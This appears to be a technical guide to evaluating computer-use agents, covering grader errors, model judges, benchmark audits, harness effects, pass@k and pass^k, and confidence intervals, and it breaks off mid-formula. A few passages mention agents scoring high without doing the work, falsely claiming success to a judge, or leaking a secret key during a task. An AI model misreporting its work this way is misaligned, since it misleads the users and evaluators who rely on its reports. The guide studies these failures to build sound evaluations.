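A single score on "unfamiliar software" can mix an agent's robustness to small changes, its transfer to new software, and its ability to learn during the test. An evaluator can separate these by giving the agent the same goals under four conditions. For expense claims, these might be:

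| Condition | Software | Memory of earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The portal used to develop the agent | Cleared |
| Changed | The same portal with one feature changed | Cleared |
| New | A different portal | Cleared |
| Practised | The different portal, after ten practice tasks there | Kept |

The three results are then:

- robustness loss = original − changed
- transfer loss = original − new
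- learning gain = practised − new

Suppose an agent's success rates are 80%, 74%, 50% and 68%, in the order of the table. Its robustness loss is 6 points, its transfer loss is 30 and its learning gain is 18. A company that will use one portal for years might accept the poor start if someone checks the early claims. The agent would be much less suitable for a contractor who has to use a different client's portal every week.

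The harness, grader and step limit should stay the same throughout, and the limit should be high enough to let the agent explore. The evaluator should run the original tasks more than once to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed. For the robustness test, each variant should change only one thing, and the evaluator should report each variant's result separately to show which changes affect performance.

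The new portal should support the same goals as the original and be about as hard for people who know neither. Otherwise, the transfer loss will partly reflect a more difficult program. If the evaluator builds the portal after the model's training ends, with neutral names and invented records, it leaves less that the model could have learned in training. The portal should also have a few rules that nobody could guess but that the agent can discover from error messages, such as a requirement to split any hotel bill by night.

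The practice tasks can use those rules but shouldn't share answers with the test tasks, or the agent could copy from its notes. The evaluator can also let the agent practise on ten tasks in the original portal before it tries the new one. If that helps as much as practising in the new portal, the agent has learned something about expense claims in general, not about the new portal.

Exploring the software before the test also counts as practice. Liu and colleagues let one agent explore GIMP in advance, so its result belongs with the practised scores. An evaluator should report how many actions such an agent took while exploring.

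## Grading the result and checking the grader

A faulty grader can lower an agent's score in unfamiliar software. If the grader for a new expense portal requires a date format that the portal doesn't use, it will reject every correct claim.

Outcome validity requires the grader to pass an attempt if and only if the agent did the task. A grader can break this condition with a false fail, which rejects completed work, or a false pass, which accepts work that is wrong or unfinished. Let s be the agent's true success rate, f the share of successful attempts that the grader fails, and g the share of unsuccessful attempts that it passes. Then:

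reported score = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)g

Suppose a grader fails 10% of successful runs and passes 5% of failed ones. An agent that truly succeeds 90% of the time will score 81.5%, and one that succeeds 10% of the time will score 13.5%, so the gap between them shrinks from 80 points to 68. An agent that succeeds one third of the time will get the right score because the false fails and false passes cancel out, but one verdict in 15 will be wrong. A plausible average score is therefore weak evidence that the grader works.

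### What each kind of grader can miss

| Grader | What it examines | Typical false fail | Typical false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | Files, records and settings after the attempt | A correct result in an unexpected form | A correct result with damage elsewhere |
| Answer matching | The agent's written reply | The right answer in different words | A wrong answer that contains the expected words |
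| Event log | Requests or commands sent during the attempt | A valid route that sends different requests | A correct request that the agent later reversed |
| Model judge | Some mix of trajectory, screenshots and files | Work that breaks a rule the judge invented | A false claim of success that the judge believed |
| Human review | The same evidence, read by a person | Work that fits another reading of the instruction | A small mistake in a long recording |

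A final-state check suits tasks that should change something, such as a booking. According to Zhu and colleagues, it should accept every state that a successful attempt could produce, and should also inspect records that the agent had no reason to touch. The second requirement is easy to neglect. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent can put a project on GitLab as requested but also expose a secret key in one of the files. A check for the project alone would pass this attempt. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore applies eight safety checks to some of its tasks, including checks for leaked credentials, damaged documents and unsafe programs left running.

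Answer matching suits questions, but small choices in the matching rule can change the grade. A rule that requires the whole reply to equal "42" fails "The total is 42", while a rule that only checks for the word "cancelled" passes "The order was not cancelled". Zhu and colleagues estimate that loose matching and an untested model judge inflated agents' measured performance on WebArena by 1.4–5.2%.

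Event logs can capture actions that leave little trace in the final state. MiniWeb's sites record every request the browser sends, so a program can confirm that an agent set a filter to 4.0 stars even if it then opened another page. A log can't show whether the agent correctly compared the prices it read, so Pham-Dinh and colleagues used a model judge to assess reasoning and other questions of meaning. The judge also received screenshots and a list of criteria.

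A model judge can assess only the evidence it receives. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) examined a judge that read the agent's trajectory but couldn't open the finished files. On one benchmark, the judge was wrong on 5.9% of criteria about literal data values, which appear in the trajectory when the agent writes them. Its error rate was 17.0% for visual presentation and 16.2% for accounting logic, since both depend on the finished document.

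### Model judges and human reviewers

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three model judges with human verdicts on attempts by Fara-7B, a small web agent. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 attempts and outside annotators labelled 106. The table gives each judge's false passes as a share of the attempts that annotators marked as failures, and its false fails as a share of those they marked as passes.

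| Judge | Underlying model | False passes, 140 / 106 attempts (%) | False fails, 140 / 106 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45 / 60 | 24 / 12 |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10 / 28 | 44 / 18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22 / 40 | 33 / 12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7 / 26 | 57 / 29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1 / 8 | 32 / 31 |

A stronger model made the two older judges stricter, which reduced false passes but increased false fails. Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier has very few false passes, but it failed nearly a third of the attempts that people passed. With the first set's error rates, an agent that succeeded half the time would score about 35%. That may be acceptable for choosing training examples, where a false pass does more harm than a false fail, but it is a serious fault in a benchmark.

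The choice of judge can greatly change a published score. Fara-7B's success rate on WebVoyager was 74.6% under the benchmark's own judge and 37.9% under the Universal Verifier. The true rate is probably between the two, because WebVoyager's judge tends to pass bad work and the Universal Verifier tends to fail good work.

Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of the improvement in their judge, the Universal Verifier, to better rubrics, the lists of criteria that it scores. Rubrics written by a model often included requirements that the user never stated. They also penalized one mistake several times when a wrong choice early in the task made later criteria impossible to meet. A model that wrote the rubric and scored the attempt in one step tended to fit the criteria to what the agent had done. The Universal Verifier therefore writes the rubric from the instruction before it sees the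 attempt. It then picks out the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, because a judge that receives hundreds at once can overlook an important one.

It also grades the process and the outcome separately. An agent that finds the right product but can't add it to the basket because the shop requires a login gets full marks for process but fails on outcome. The outcome grade shows whether the user got the product, while the process grade is more useful for improving the agent.

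Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. When the outside annotators saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on the outcome, nearly all from success to failure. They may have noticed mistakes they had missed, or a confident explanation may have swayed them. Reviewers also need a shared definition of success. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 attempts that another project's experts had marked as successful, and rejected eight under their own guidelines. Evaluators should therefore settle questions such as whether rounding $5.95 to $6 is acceptable before anyone starts labelling.

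### OSWorld 2.0's checkpoints

OSWorld 2.0 grades the final state of each task against a list of checkpoints, with an average of 27.25 per task. The checkpoints have different weights, and the agent can satisfy them in any order. For an expense claim, one checkpoint might cover the account code for the flights and another the amount of the hotel bill.

Programs check most of the results. Model judges handle questions that are hard to reduce to a rule, such as whether an edited image meets its visual requirements. They contribute 11.53% of the total score, and no more than half the score on any task. Each judge answers yes-or-no questions instead of giving a general mark. The XLANG Lab accepts a judge's prompt only after testing it on correct results and on incorrect ones that look similar.

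The lab also compared the verdicts of four candidate judges with human verdicts on three states from each of 20 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge the lab uses, matched the human verdicts on 98.5% of checkpoints, and the other three matched them on 93.0% to 94.9%. The judges were generally more reliable on text than on images.

Even a low error rate can matter when a task has many checkpoints. If each of 27 checks wrongly rejected correct work 1% of the time, independently of the others, a perfect attempt would be marked as failed 24% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁷) if passing required every check. Its average partial score would still be 99% if the checks had equal weights. Programs usually give the same verdict on the same result, so in practice a faulty check would fail every attempt that finishes in a particular way. If many attempts miss the same checkpoint and no others, the evaluator should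 inspect that checkpoint before blaming the agents.

The lab checks whether its graders accept wrong results or reject correct ones. Two annotators complete each task, a coding agent writes tests for the grader, and several leading agents attempt the task. These trials can reveal a check that is too loose. For example, if the task is to find the shortest walking route but the grader inspects only the places along the way, a driving route would pass. The trials can also reveal a check that rejects results over harmless differences in formatting. If the lab can't list the acceptable results, it makes the instruction more specific or drops the task.

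### OSWorld-Pro and the steps along the way

A final-state grader can't show where an attempt went wrong or how directly the agent worked. *OSWORLD-PRO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades the process instead. It divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, and each subgoal depends on earlier ones.

Annotators labelled every step of a set of recorded attempts, marking which subgoal the step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress and whether it finished the subgoal. This took over 5,000 hours and produced more than 67,000 labels. Labelling a single task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours, so the researchers use a model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, to grade new agents.

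The judge matched the human verdict on whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for an independent human reviewer. It was much worse at recognising impossible subgoals. Its macro-F1 on that question, a measure of accuracy that gives rare and common labels equal weight, was 61.9, compared with 91.6 for people. It is hard to tell from a recording whether a menu option doesn't exist or the agent hasn't found it.

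The headline score is the share of tasks in which the agent completed every subgoal that was possible. People decided which subgoals were possible, and the grading model judged whether the agent completed them. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4% on OSWorld. This difference doesn't measure the effect of grading the process, because the two benchmarks have different tasks. Tasks need an average of 3.45 applications in OSWorld-Pro and 1.34 in OSWorld, and 79 of OSWorld-Pro's tasks use unfamiliar versions of Linux or its desktop. To isolate the effect of the grading method, the researchers would have had to grade the same attempts both ways.

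Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, at 77.7%, but it led Opus 5 by only six tasks, a gap that errors by the judge could easily explain. The judge grades a single subgoal correctly 94.1% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would grade all nine subgoals of a task correctly only about 58% of the time (0.941⁹). Its errors probably cluster in difficult attempts, which would make that figure higher, but a score that requires every subgoal is still clearly less reliable than the grade on a single subgoal.

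The method counts a subgoal as complete if any step completed it, so an agent could finish a table, accidentally delete it and still receive credit. Checking the final state would reveal the deletion.

Process grading is most useful for showing how agents work. Opus 5 once spent 59 steps on actions that had nothing to do with its goal. It spent an average of 9.5 steps on each impossible subgoal, while Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8. GPT-5.6 Sol needed 4.9 steps per completed subgoal, and MiniMax M3 needed 21.2. A company that pays for every step would care about these differences even if the final results were the same.

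### How often verdicts are wrong

The best direct evidence on false fails is the July 2026 audit by Dong and colleagues, which found that 15.3% of 150 failure verdicts were wrong. The table separates grader errors from broken tasks for each benchmark and counts the attempts where the evidence was inconclusive.

| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Audited | Grader error | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
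|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of files and programs | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Answer, web address and page state | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | The same, with visual checks | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Database records and fields | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | Answer against a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same rate of wrong verdicts but need different fixes. WebArena's answer matching rejected acceptable replies, while AssistantBench sent agents to websites that blocked them. WorkArena had no wrong verdicts, which suggests that database records are easier to grade than written answers, though 24 attempts are too few to rule out occasional errors.

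The total also depends on who did the auditing. Two language models labelled all 150 attempts, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every case on which the models disagreed. On those 104, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for one of the models to 20.2% for one of the human groups. Without screenshots, one model found eight grader errors instead of 14, and the other found six instead of ten. Grader errors are therefore harder to find when a benchmark publishes only text logs.

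The audit left out passes, but *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) checked every passing attempt by an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of OSWorld, and found no false passes. Two annotators then reviewed the failures. One found 37 false fails and the other found 35, and they agreed on 34. If the run covered all 369 tasks, the grader lowered this agent's score by more than nine percentage points.

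*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents, shows a similar imbalance. Of the 28 faults the researchers found in their own graders, 24 caused false fails and two caused false passes. They had at first blamed the model in all but one case. Scripted checks may really produce more false fails, because it is hard to foresee every correct result. But researchers also tend to look more closely at surprising failures than at surprising successes, so they are more likely to notice false fails.

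False passes can still be a serious problem. On some benchmarks, agents have received high scores without doing the work. Zhu and colleagues applied their Agentic Benchmark Checklist to ten widely used benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten had incomplete reporting.

### Repairing OSWorld and auditing the repairs

OSWorld's developers spent more than 400 hours checking the benchmark before its release in April 2024. By July 2025, outside organisations and other users had reported about 300 problems (XLANG Lab, *Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025). About ten people spent roughly two months fixing them.

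Many of the faults were graders that accepted too few correct results. One task asked for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. Some agents selected both paragraphs together, which also changed the empty line between them, while others changed each paragraph separately. Both results are reasonable, so the grader should accept either. Other graders rejected spreadsheets whose formulas differed from the reference but gave the same values. The developers had also marked some tasks as impossible because they hadn't thought of a workaround, such as installing an extension to change the background of a code editor.

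XLANG Lab mostly changed the graders rather than the instructions, to keep new scores as comparable as possible with old ones. It rewrote instructions only where necessary, for example to specify a file format. In the graders, it added alternative correct answers, tolerated small differences in colour and ignored formatting that didn't affect the content, such as a dollar sign in a currency field. These changes reduce false fails but can introduce false passes if a new rule is too generous.

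The repairs didn't remove every fault. Dong and colleagues found ten wrong verdicts among 57 failures on the repaired version of OSWorld, and the false fails in *Agentic Reward Modeling* also came from that version.

Automated audits can search much larger collections of tasks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks in May 2026. The model compared each task's instruction, environment settings and grading code to find conflicts. In one kind of conflict, the instruction is to sort records, without specifying an order, but the test accepts only descending order.

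The auditor reported a major problem in 25.7% of the tasks and a minor one in another 15.1%. A major problem is one that expertise can't overcome, such as missing information or a test that measures something else. On OSWorld-Verified, it reported major problems in 60 of 369 tasks and minor ones in 75.

The auditor's findings are unconfirmed until someone investigates them. When people reviewed 56 of the major findings, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. The auditor also misses faults. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues compared its findings on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with 21 problems that the maintainers had fixed independently. The auditor had fully identified only 14, even though it could read recordings of agents' attempts as well as the task files.

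Excluding the tasks with reported problems raised average performance by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Some of the excluded tasks may have been hard rather than faulty, so these increases don't show exactly how much the faults lowered the scores. An automated audit is best for deciding which tasks people should examine first.

### Why defective tasks matter more at high scores

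A small share of defective tasks makes little difference while agents fail most of a benchmark, but it can account for most of the remaining failures once they do well. If a share d of the tasks can't be passed and an agent's score is s, then:

share of failures due to defective tasks = d / (1 − s)

Suppose 5% of tasks are defective and can't be passed, so no agent can score above 95%. If an agent scores 50%, defective tasks account for a tenth of its failures (5/50). If it scores 90%, they account for half (5/10).

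Defective tasks also make strong agents look more similar than they are. If the same 5% of tasks cannot be passed, agents that score 90% and 92% fail 10% and 8% of all tasks, but 5.3% and 3.2% of the tasks that can be passed. On those tasks, the better agent makes two fifths fewer mistakes.

OSWorld-Verified may be close to this situation. If all 60 tasks with reported major problems were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.7%, almost exactly what the Claude Opus models had reached by mid-2026. The match could be a coincidence, because human reviewers fully confirmed less than three quarters of the major findings they checked, and a task with a major problem may have a grader that is too lenient rather than too strict. Comparing the 60 tasks with those that leading agents fail would show how much of the gap between their scores and 100% is due to the agents rather than to faulty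 tasks.

### Validating a grader

An evaluator can find many of these faults by testing the grader on attempts whose correct verdict is already known. For a task that asks the agent to submit an expense claim, the procedure could be:

1. **Write down what counts as success.** List what the claim must contain, which variations are acceptable and which existing records must stay the same. Do this before seeing any agent's attempt.
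2. **Make correct attempts.** Have at least two people complete the task from the instruction alone, by different routes where possible. Add harmless variations, such as listing the receipts in another order. Every attempt should pass.
3. **Make near-correct attempts.** Start from a correct claim and introduce one mistake at a time: a wrong amount, a missing receipt, a claim saved but not submitted, or an old claim changed by accident. Each should fail, and at the check that covers the mistake.
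4. **Make empty attempts.** In one, do nothing. In another, change nothing but report that the claim is finished. Both should fail, and a partial score should give no credit for anything that was already true at the start.
5. **Review real attempts.** Run several agents, then have people label a random sample of passes and a random sample of failures without seeing the grader's verdicts.

The correct attempts in the second step should follow the instruction, not the reference solution. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* explains that a reference solution can pass because it shares an assumption with the grader, even if an attempt that follows the instruction exactly would fail. In one case, the program that produced the reference answers repaired a shape before measuring its area, while the grading code didn't, so the two defined area differently.

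Testing a grader on made-up attempts isn't enough. Pham-Dinh and colleagues tested MiniWeb's graders on 183 complete human attempts, 183 that stopped before the last required action and 183 that were empty. The checks based on the event log were right in 98.9% of cases and the model judge in 98.2%. But when people reviewed 120 real attempts by agents, they found that the log checks were right in only 88.9% and the judge in 92.2%.

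Real agents make stranger mistakes and find more unusual solutions than people invent for a test. The researchers had also kept only human attempts that passed MiniWeb's grader, so this test could show little about correct work that the grader would reject. An evaluator should keep every correct attempt that the grader rejects and find out why.

Evaluators can also use the review in the last step to estimate how far off the score is. Suppose an agent passes 300 of 500 tasks, or 60%. Reviewers examine 50 passes and find one that should have failed, then examine 50 failures and find eight that should have passed. If the samples are typical, about 294 of the 300 passes are genuine and about 32 of the 200 failures were successes, so the agent completed about 326 tasks, or 65%. Evaluators should report both the original and corrected scores, along with the number of attempts reviewed. After any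 change to the grader, they should rerun all the known cases and regrade every agent, because a fix that helps one agent may affect the others differently.

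## Running the agents and computing the uncertainty

Even with a perfect grader, a score depends on how the evaluator ran the agent and on chance. The same model can score above 80% with one harness and below 30% with another, and two runs with the same settings can differ by several points. Readers therefore need to know the settings used and the score's margin of error.

### Settings to fix and report

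The table lists settings that can change a score, with examples from the June 2026 runs in *OSWorld 2.0*.

| Setting | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and provider | Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic |
| Harness | Code version and prompts | Anthropic's computer-use tool for Claude models, Python mouse and keyboard code for the rest |
| Observations | Format, resolution and history | Screenshots |
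| Actions | Interfaces, and actions allowed per response | One in some runs, several in others |
| Limits | Steps, tokens and time | 500 steps, and 16,000 output tokens per response for most models |
| Reasoning effort | Setting, and tokens actually used | The highest available for most models |
| Timing | Pauses and timeouts | A three-second pause after each action |
| Environment | Release number and task list | Release v2026.06.24, with 108 tasks |
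| Cost | Average per task | About $72 for Claude Opus 4.8 with several actions per response |

The same step limit can allow different amounts of work, depending on how many actions the model can take per step. A step in these runs is one response from the model. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 597 actions in 161 steps when it could take several actions per response, and 318 actions in 318 steps when it could take only one. It completed 18.2% of tasks with several actions per response and 13.9% with one, but this gap is about five tasks and could be due to chance. Evaluators should report both steps and actions.

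Evaluators should check how often agents run out of steps. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps, so a higher limit probably wouldn't have helped. But on ComponentBench, the small model UI-TARS-1.5-7B used all 20 steps on 87% of tasks, so it might have completed more of them with a higher limit.

Names for reasoning effort levels aren't comparable across providers, because each provider defines its own levels. Token counts are easier to compare. At their highest settings, Claude Opus 4.8 produced about 224,000 output tokens per task and GPT-5.5 produced about 37,000.

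A harness may ask the model to redo a malformed response as a normal part of running an agent. An evaluator may also rerun an attempt after a server crash, which is fair if the rule is set in advance and applies to every agent. But rerunning an attempt because the agent failed gives the agent the grader's verdict, which a real user may not have. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let an agent built on GPT-5 retry up to five times after learning that it had failed, its success rate on OSWorld rose from 57.6% to 64.5%.

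One run of Claude Opus 4.8 on all 108 tasks costs about $7,800, at $72 per attempt. Dividing the cost per attempt by the completion rate gives about $350 per completed task. The equivalent for GPT-5.5 is about $200. It completed fewer tasks, but each attempt cost much less.

### The same model through different interfaces

Guan and colleagues measured how the interface affects ComponentBench scores by running six general models in a single harness, changing only what the agent saw and how it pointed to a control. In the page-structure version, the agent received a screenshot and the accessibility tree, and chose elements by number. In the numbered-label version, it received a screenshot with a number drawn on each control. In the third version, it received only the screenshot and had to give coordinates. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model passed.

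| Model | Page structure | Numbered labels | Screenshot and coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 74.7 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7 | 73.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 54.4 | 50.5 |

GPT-5 mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 when given page structure. When it had to work from screenshots and coordinates, its score fell by 34 points and it trailed GPT-5.4 by 35 points. Which model is better at using web controls therefore depends on the interface, so the evaluator has to specify it.

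The best interface also depends on how cluttered the page is. GPT-5.4 did 4.5 points better with coordinates than with page structure on uncluttered pages, but 9.7 points worse on moderately cluttered ones. An evaluator who tested only on uncluttered pages would choose the wrong interface for a crowded business portal.

These scores may underestimate what the models can do in their developers' own products. The researchers ran the GPT models through OpenAI's general chat interface instead of its computer-use interface, and their harness didn't show the mouse pointer.

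### Which parts of a harness matter

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, measured even larger effects on 55 OSWorld tasks. They compared two ways for a model to request an action. One was a single tool that took the action type as an argument and used a coordinate grid from 0 to 999. The other was a set of separate functions for each action, such as clicking or dragging, and used pixel coordinates.

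Switching from the single tool to separate functions lowered Qwen3.8 Flash Next's average score, counting partial credit, from 81.64 to 28.90 and raised Kimi K3's from 32.72 to 87.66. Either model could therefore appear far better than the other, depending on which interface the evaluation used.

Much of Qwen's loss came from formatting errors. Attempts that ended after three invalid responses in a row rose from 2 to 20, and attempts that used up all 50 allowed responses rose from 2 to 16. In one task, inserting an audio file into a presentation, the model wrote a click's horizontal position as the list "[780]" instead of the number "780". The harness rejected the response and repeated the request without explaining the error. After three rejections the attempt ended with a score of zero, before the agent had done anything on the desktop.

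That zero doesn't measure whether the model can edit a presentation. When the researchers added an error message, the model made another formatting mistake on the same task, corrected it and earned full credit. With error messages, it recovered from 98.7% of invalid first responses across all the harnesses they tried. But 38% of the attempts in which it recovered still scored zero, so the model had other problems too. Many practical harnesses explain errors, so the 53-point fall probably overstates what a careful developer would see.

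Zhao and colleagues ran eight models on 126 harnesses, made by combining three action interfaces, three output formats, seven arrangements of history and screenshots, and two image resolutions.

- **Action interface:** This had the largest average effect for six of the eight models.
- **Output format:** Changing how the model wrote its requests shifted Kimi K3's score by 21 points on average. For Qwen3.8 Flash Next, moving from the provider's standard tool calls to blocks of Python-style text cost 2 points with the single tool but gained 15 with separate functions.
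- **History:** With one screenshot, replacing the full history with brief notes on past actions lowered every model's score, by between 7 and 24 points.
- **Screenshots:** Increasing the number from five to ten changed average scores by less than 2 points. In a separate test, Qwen3.8 Flash Next improved from 77 to 85 when it had three screenshots instead of one, but more than three didn't help.
- **Resolution:** Smaller images helped Qwen3.8 Flash Next and hurt DeepSeek v4.1 Flash.

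Stronger models' scores also varied across harnesses. GPT-6 Astra ranged from 58 to 94, and Claude Fable 5 from 14 to 94. The best and worst of 126 results partly reflect luck, because the main experiment ran each task once per harness. When the researchers ran Qwen3.8 Flash Next three times with one harness, its average ranged from 70 to 83. A 10-point difference between two harnesses on these 55 tasks could therefore be chance, but a 50-point difference could not.

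### One common harness or each model's best

Evaluators can use a common harness to find out which model does better under the same conditions, or a tailored harness to find out how well each model can do after developers have fitted the software to it.

Using the same harness for every model can still favor one of them. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with two harnesses. One was their own minimal harness, which no developer had used to train the models. The other, R2E-Gym, had been used to train one of the models, DeepSWE-preview. With the minimal harness, Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% over ten runs and DeepSWE-preview 31.4%, a 32-point gap. With R2E-Gym, they averaged 34.9% and 34.4%.

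Tailoring has a different weakness, since the result partly measures the developers' effort. If they spend a month adjusting the harness for one model and an afternoon on another, the gap between the scores is a poor measure of the difference between the models. Evaluators should give each model the same time and budget for tuning, and tune on tasks that aren't in the test. They should also publish the common-harness result, because the two results can differ as much as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3.

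Researchers making a general claim about a model need several harnesses. For that purpose, Zhao and colleagues propose a Harness Index. If μ is a model's average score on a task across harnesses and σ is the standard deviation of those scores, then:

Harness Index = 100 − √((100 − μ)² + σ²)

A model's overall index is the average of its indexes on all tasks. A model that scores 50 on a task with every harness has an index of 50 for that task. If it scores 100 with half of the harnesses and 0 with the others, its average score is still 50, but its index is 29. Kimi K3 scored 96 with its best harness, but its index was 38, while GPT-6 Astra's index was 74. The index gives all 126 harnesses equal weight, including some that few developers would choose, so it is of little use to a buyer who will use only one harness.

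### Success at least once and success every time

Repeated attempts at a task support two different measures. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent has probability p of success on each attempt, independent of the others, then:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a pass@3 of 97.3% and a pass^3 of 34.3%. Pass@3 is relevant if someone can recognise a good result and discard the others, as when a designer picks one of three drafts. Pass^3 is relevant to unattended work, such as a payment that the agent must make correctly every month.

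These formulas apply to a single task. An average success rate over many tasks can be misleading, because two agents with the same average can differ greatly in consistency. An agent that always completes half of its tasks and never completes the others has a pass^3 of 50%, while one with a 50% chance on every task has a pass^3 of 12.5%.

Evaluators should therefore calculate each measure for each task and then average. With n attempts at a task and c successes:

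- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With seven successes in ten attempts, pass^3 is 35/120, or 29.2%. Cubing the observed 70% gives 34.3%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average because the observed rate is uncertain.

In experiments by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, the GPT-5 agent succeeded on 57.6% of attempts at OSWorld tasks and completed 45.4% of the tasks in all three runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only about 19% in all three. So the agent was fairly consistent on many tasks, but far from reliable overall. In ten runs, it completed about 78% of tasks at least once and only about 36% every time.

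The gap can be wider on difficult tasks. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and scheduling problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 11 of the 34 hard tasks in at least one of three runs, but solved only one task in all three.

### Why identical runs differ

A model normally chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting it to zero should make the model choose the most likely word every time. But small differences in how servers group requests and round numbers can still change a word, and the agent's later steps then diverge from those in other runs.

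Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of a coding task at temperature zero that matched for the first 93 tokens, after which one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". In the first run, the agent searched one file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the second it searched more widely and solved the task. Across 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature, the highest and lowest scores from ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

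Setting the temperature to zero can also change the ability the evaluator wants to measure. It lowered DeepSWE-preview's average with the minimal harness from 31.4% to 20.4%. Evaluators should use the temperature they expect in real use and measure the variation it produces.

Some of the variation comes from the task. An agent may interpret a vague instruction differently on each run, and the grader may accept only one reading. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote OSWorld's instructions to state the grading criteria more clearly, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent completed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%.

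In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency separately from success. They ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, their consistency score is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks. An agent that always fails gets a perfect 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate. With five runs, the score is also too high for inconsistent agents, because an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0. Even so, consistency was modest for all 15 models. Over two years of releases, a broader reliability score that includes consistency improved much less than accuracy. The study used only one harness per benchmark, and other harnesses might give different results.

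An agent's average score can stay the same between runs while its results on individual tasks change. Guan and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 tasks using screenshots and coordinates. It scored 52.5% both times, but the verdict changed on 17.3% of the tasks, equally often in each direction. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, reports five runs in which one agent passed 15 of 32 scenarios every time, failed one every time and was inconsistent on the other 16. An evaluator who reads trajectories to explain a failure should check whether the agent fails that task regularly.

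### The interval around 20.6%

Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks. With one attempt per task, the standard error of a success rate p on n tasks is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.206 × 0.794 / 108) ≈ 3.9 points

A rough 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 13% to 28%. The Wilson interval is more accurate for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. With z = 1.96, it is:

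(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives about 14% to 29%. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.7, at 18.2%, gives about 12% to 27%.

Neither percentage matches a whole number of tasks out of 108, since 22 tasks would be 20.4% and 20 would be 18.5%. The published figures may be averages over several runs or exclude some attempts. Reporting the number of successes and attempts would make clear how they were calculated.

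The interval treats the tasks as a random sample of a larger set of similar work and doesn't account for how the annotators chose them. It also assumes that the tasks are independent, which is often false because agents tend to pass or fail tasks from the same template or website together. If m tasks come from each template and the correlation between their results is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five tasks per template and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so 100 tasks give about as much information as 33 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply standard statistics like these to language models. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports that many agent benchmarks still publish single runs without intervals.

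### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.7 by 2.4 points. If the agents had attempted separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 5.4 points, the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The 95% interval would run from about −8 to +13 points, so either agent could be better.

But both attempted the same tasks, and a paired comparison makes use of this. It ignores the tasks on which the agents had the same result and counts only those that one completed and the other failed. Let b be the number that only the first agent completed and c the number that only the second completed. The lead is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is:

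√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

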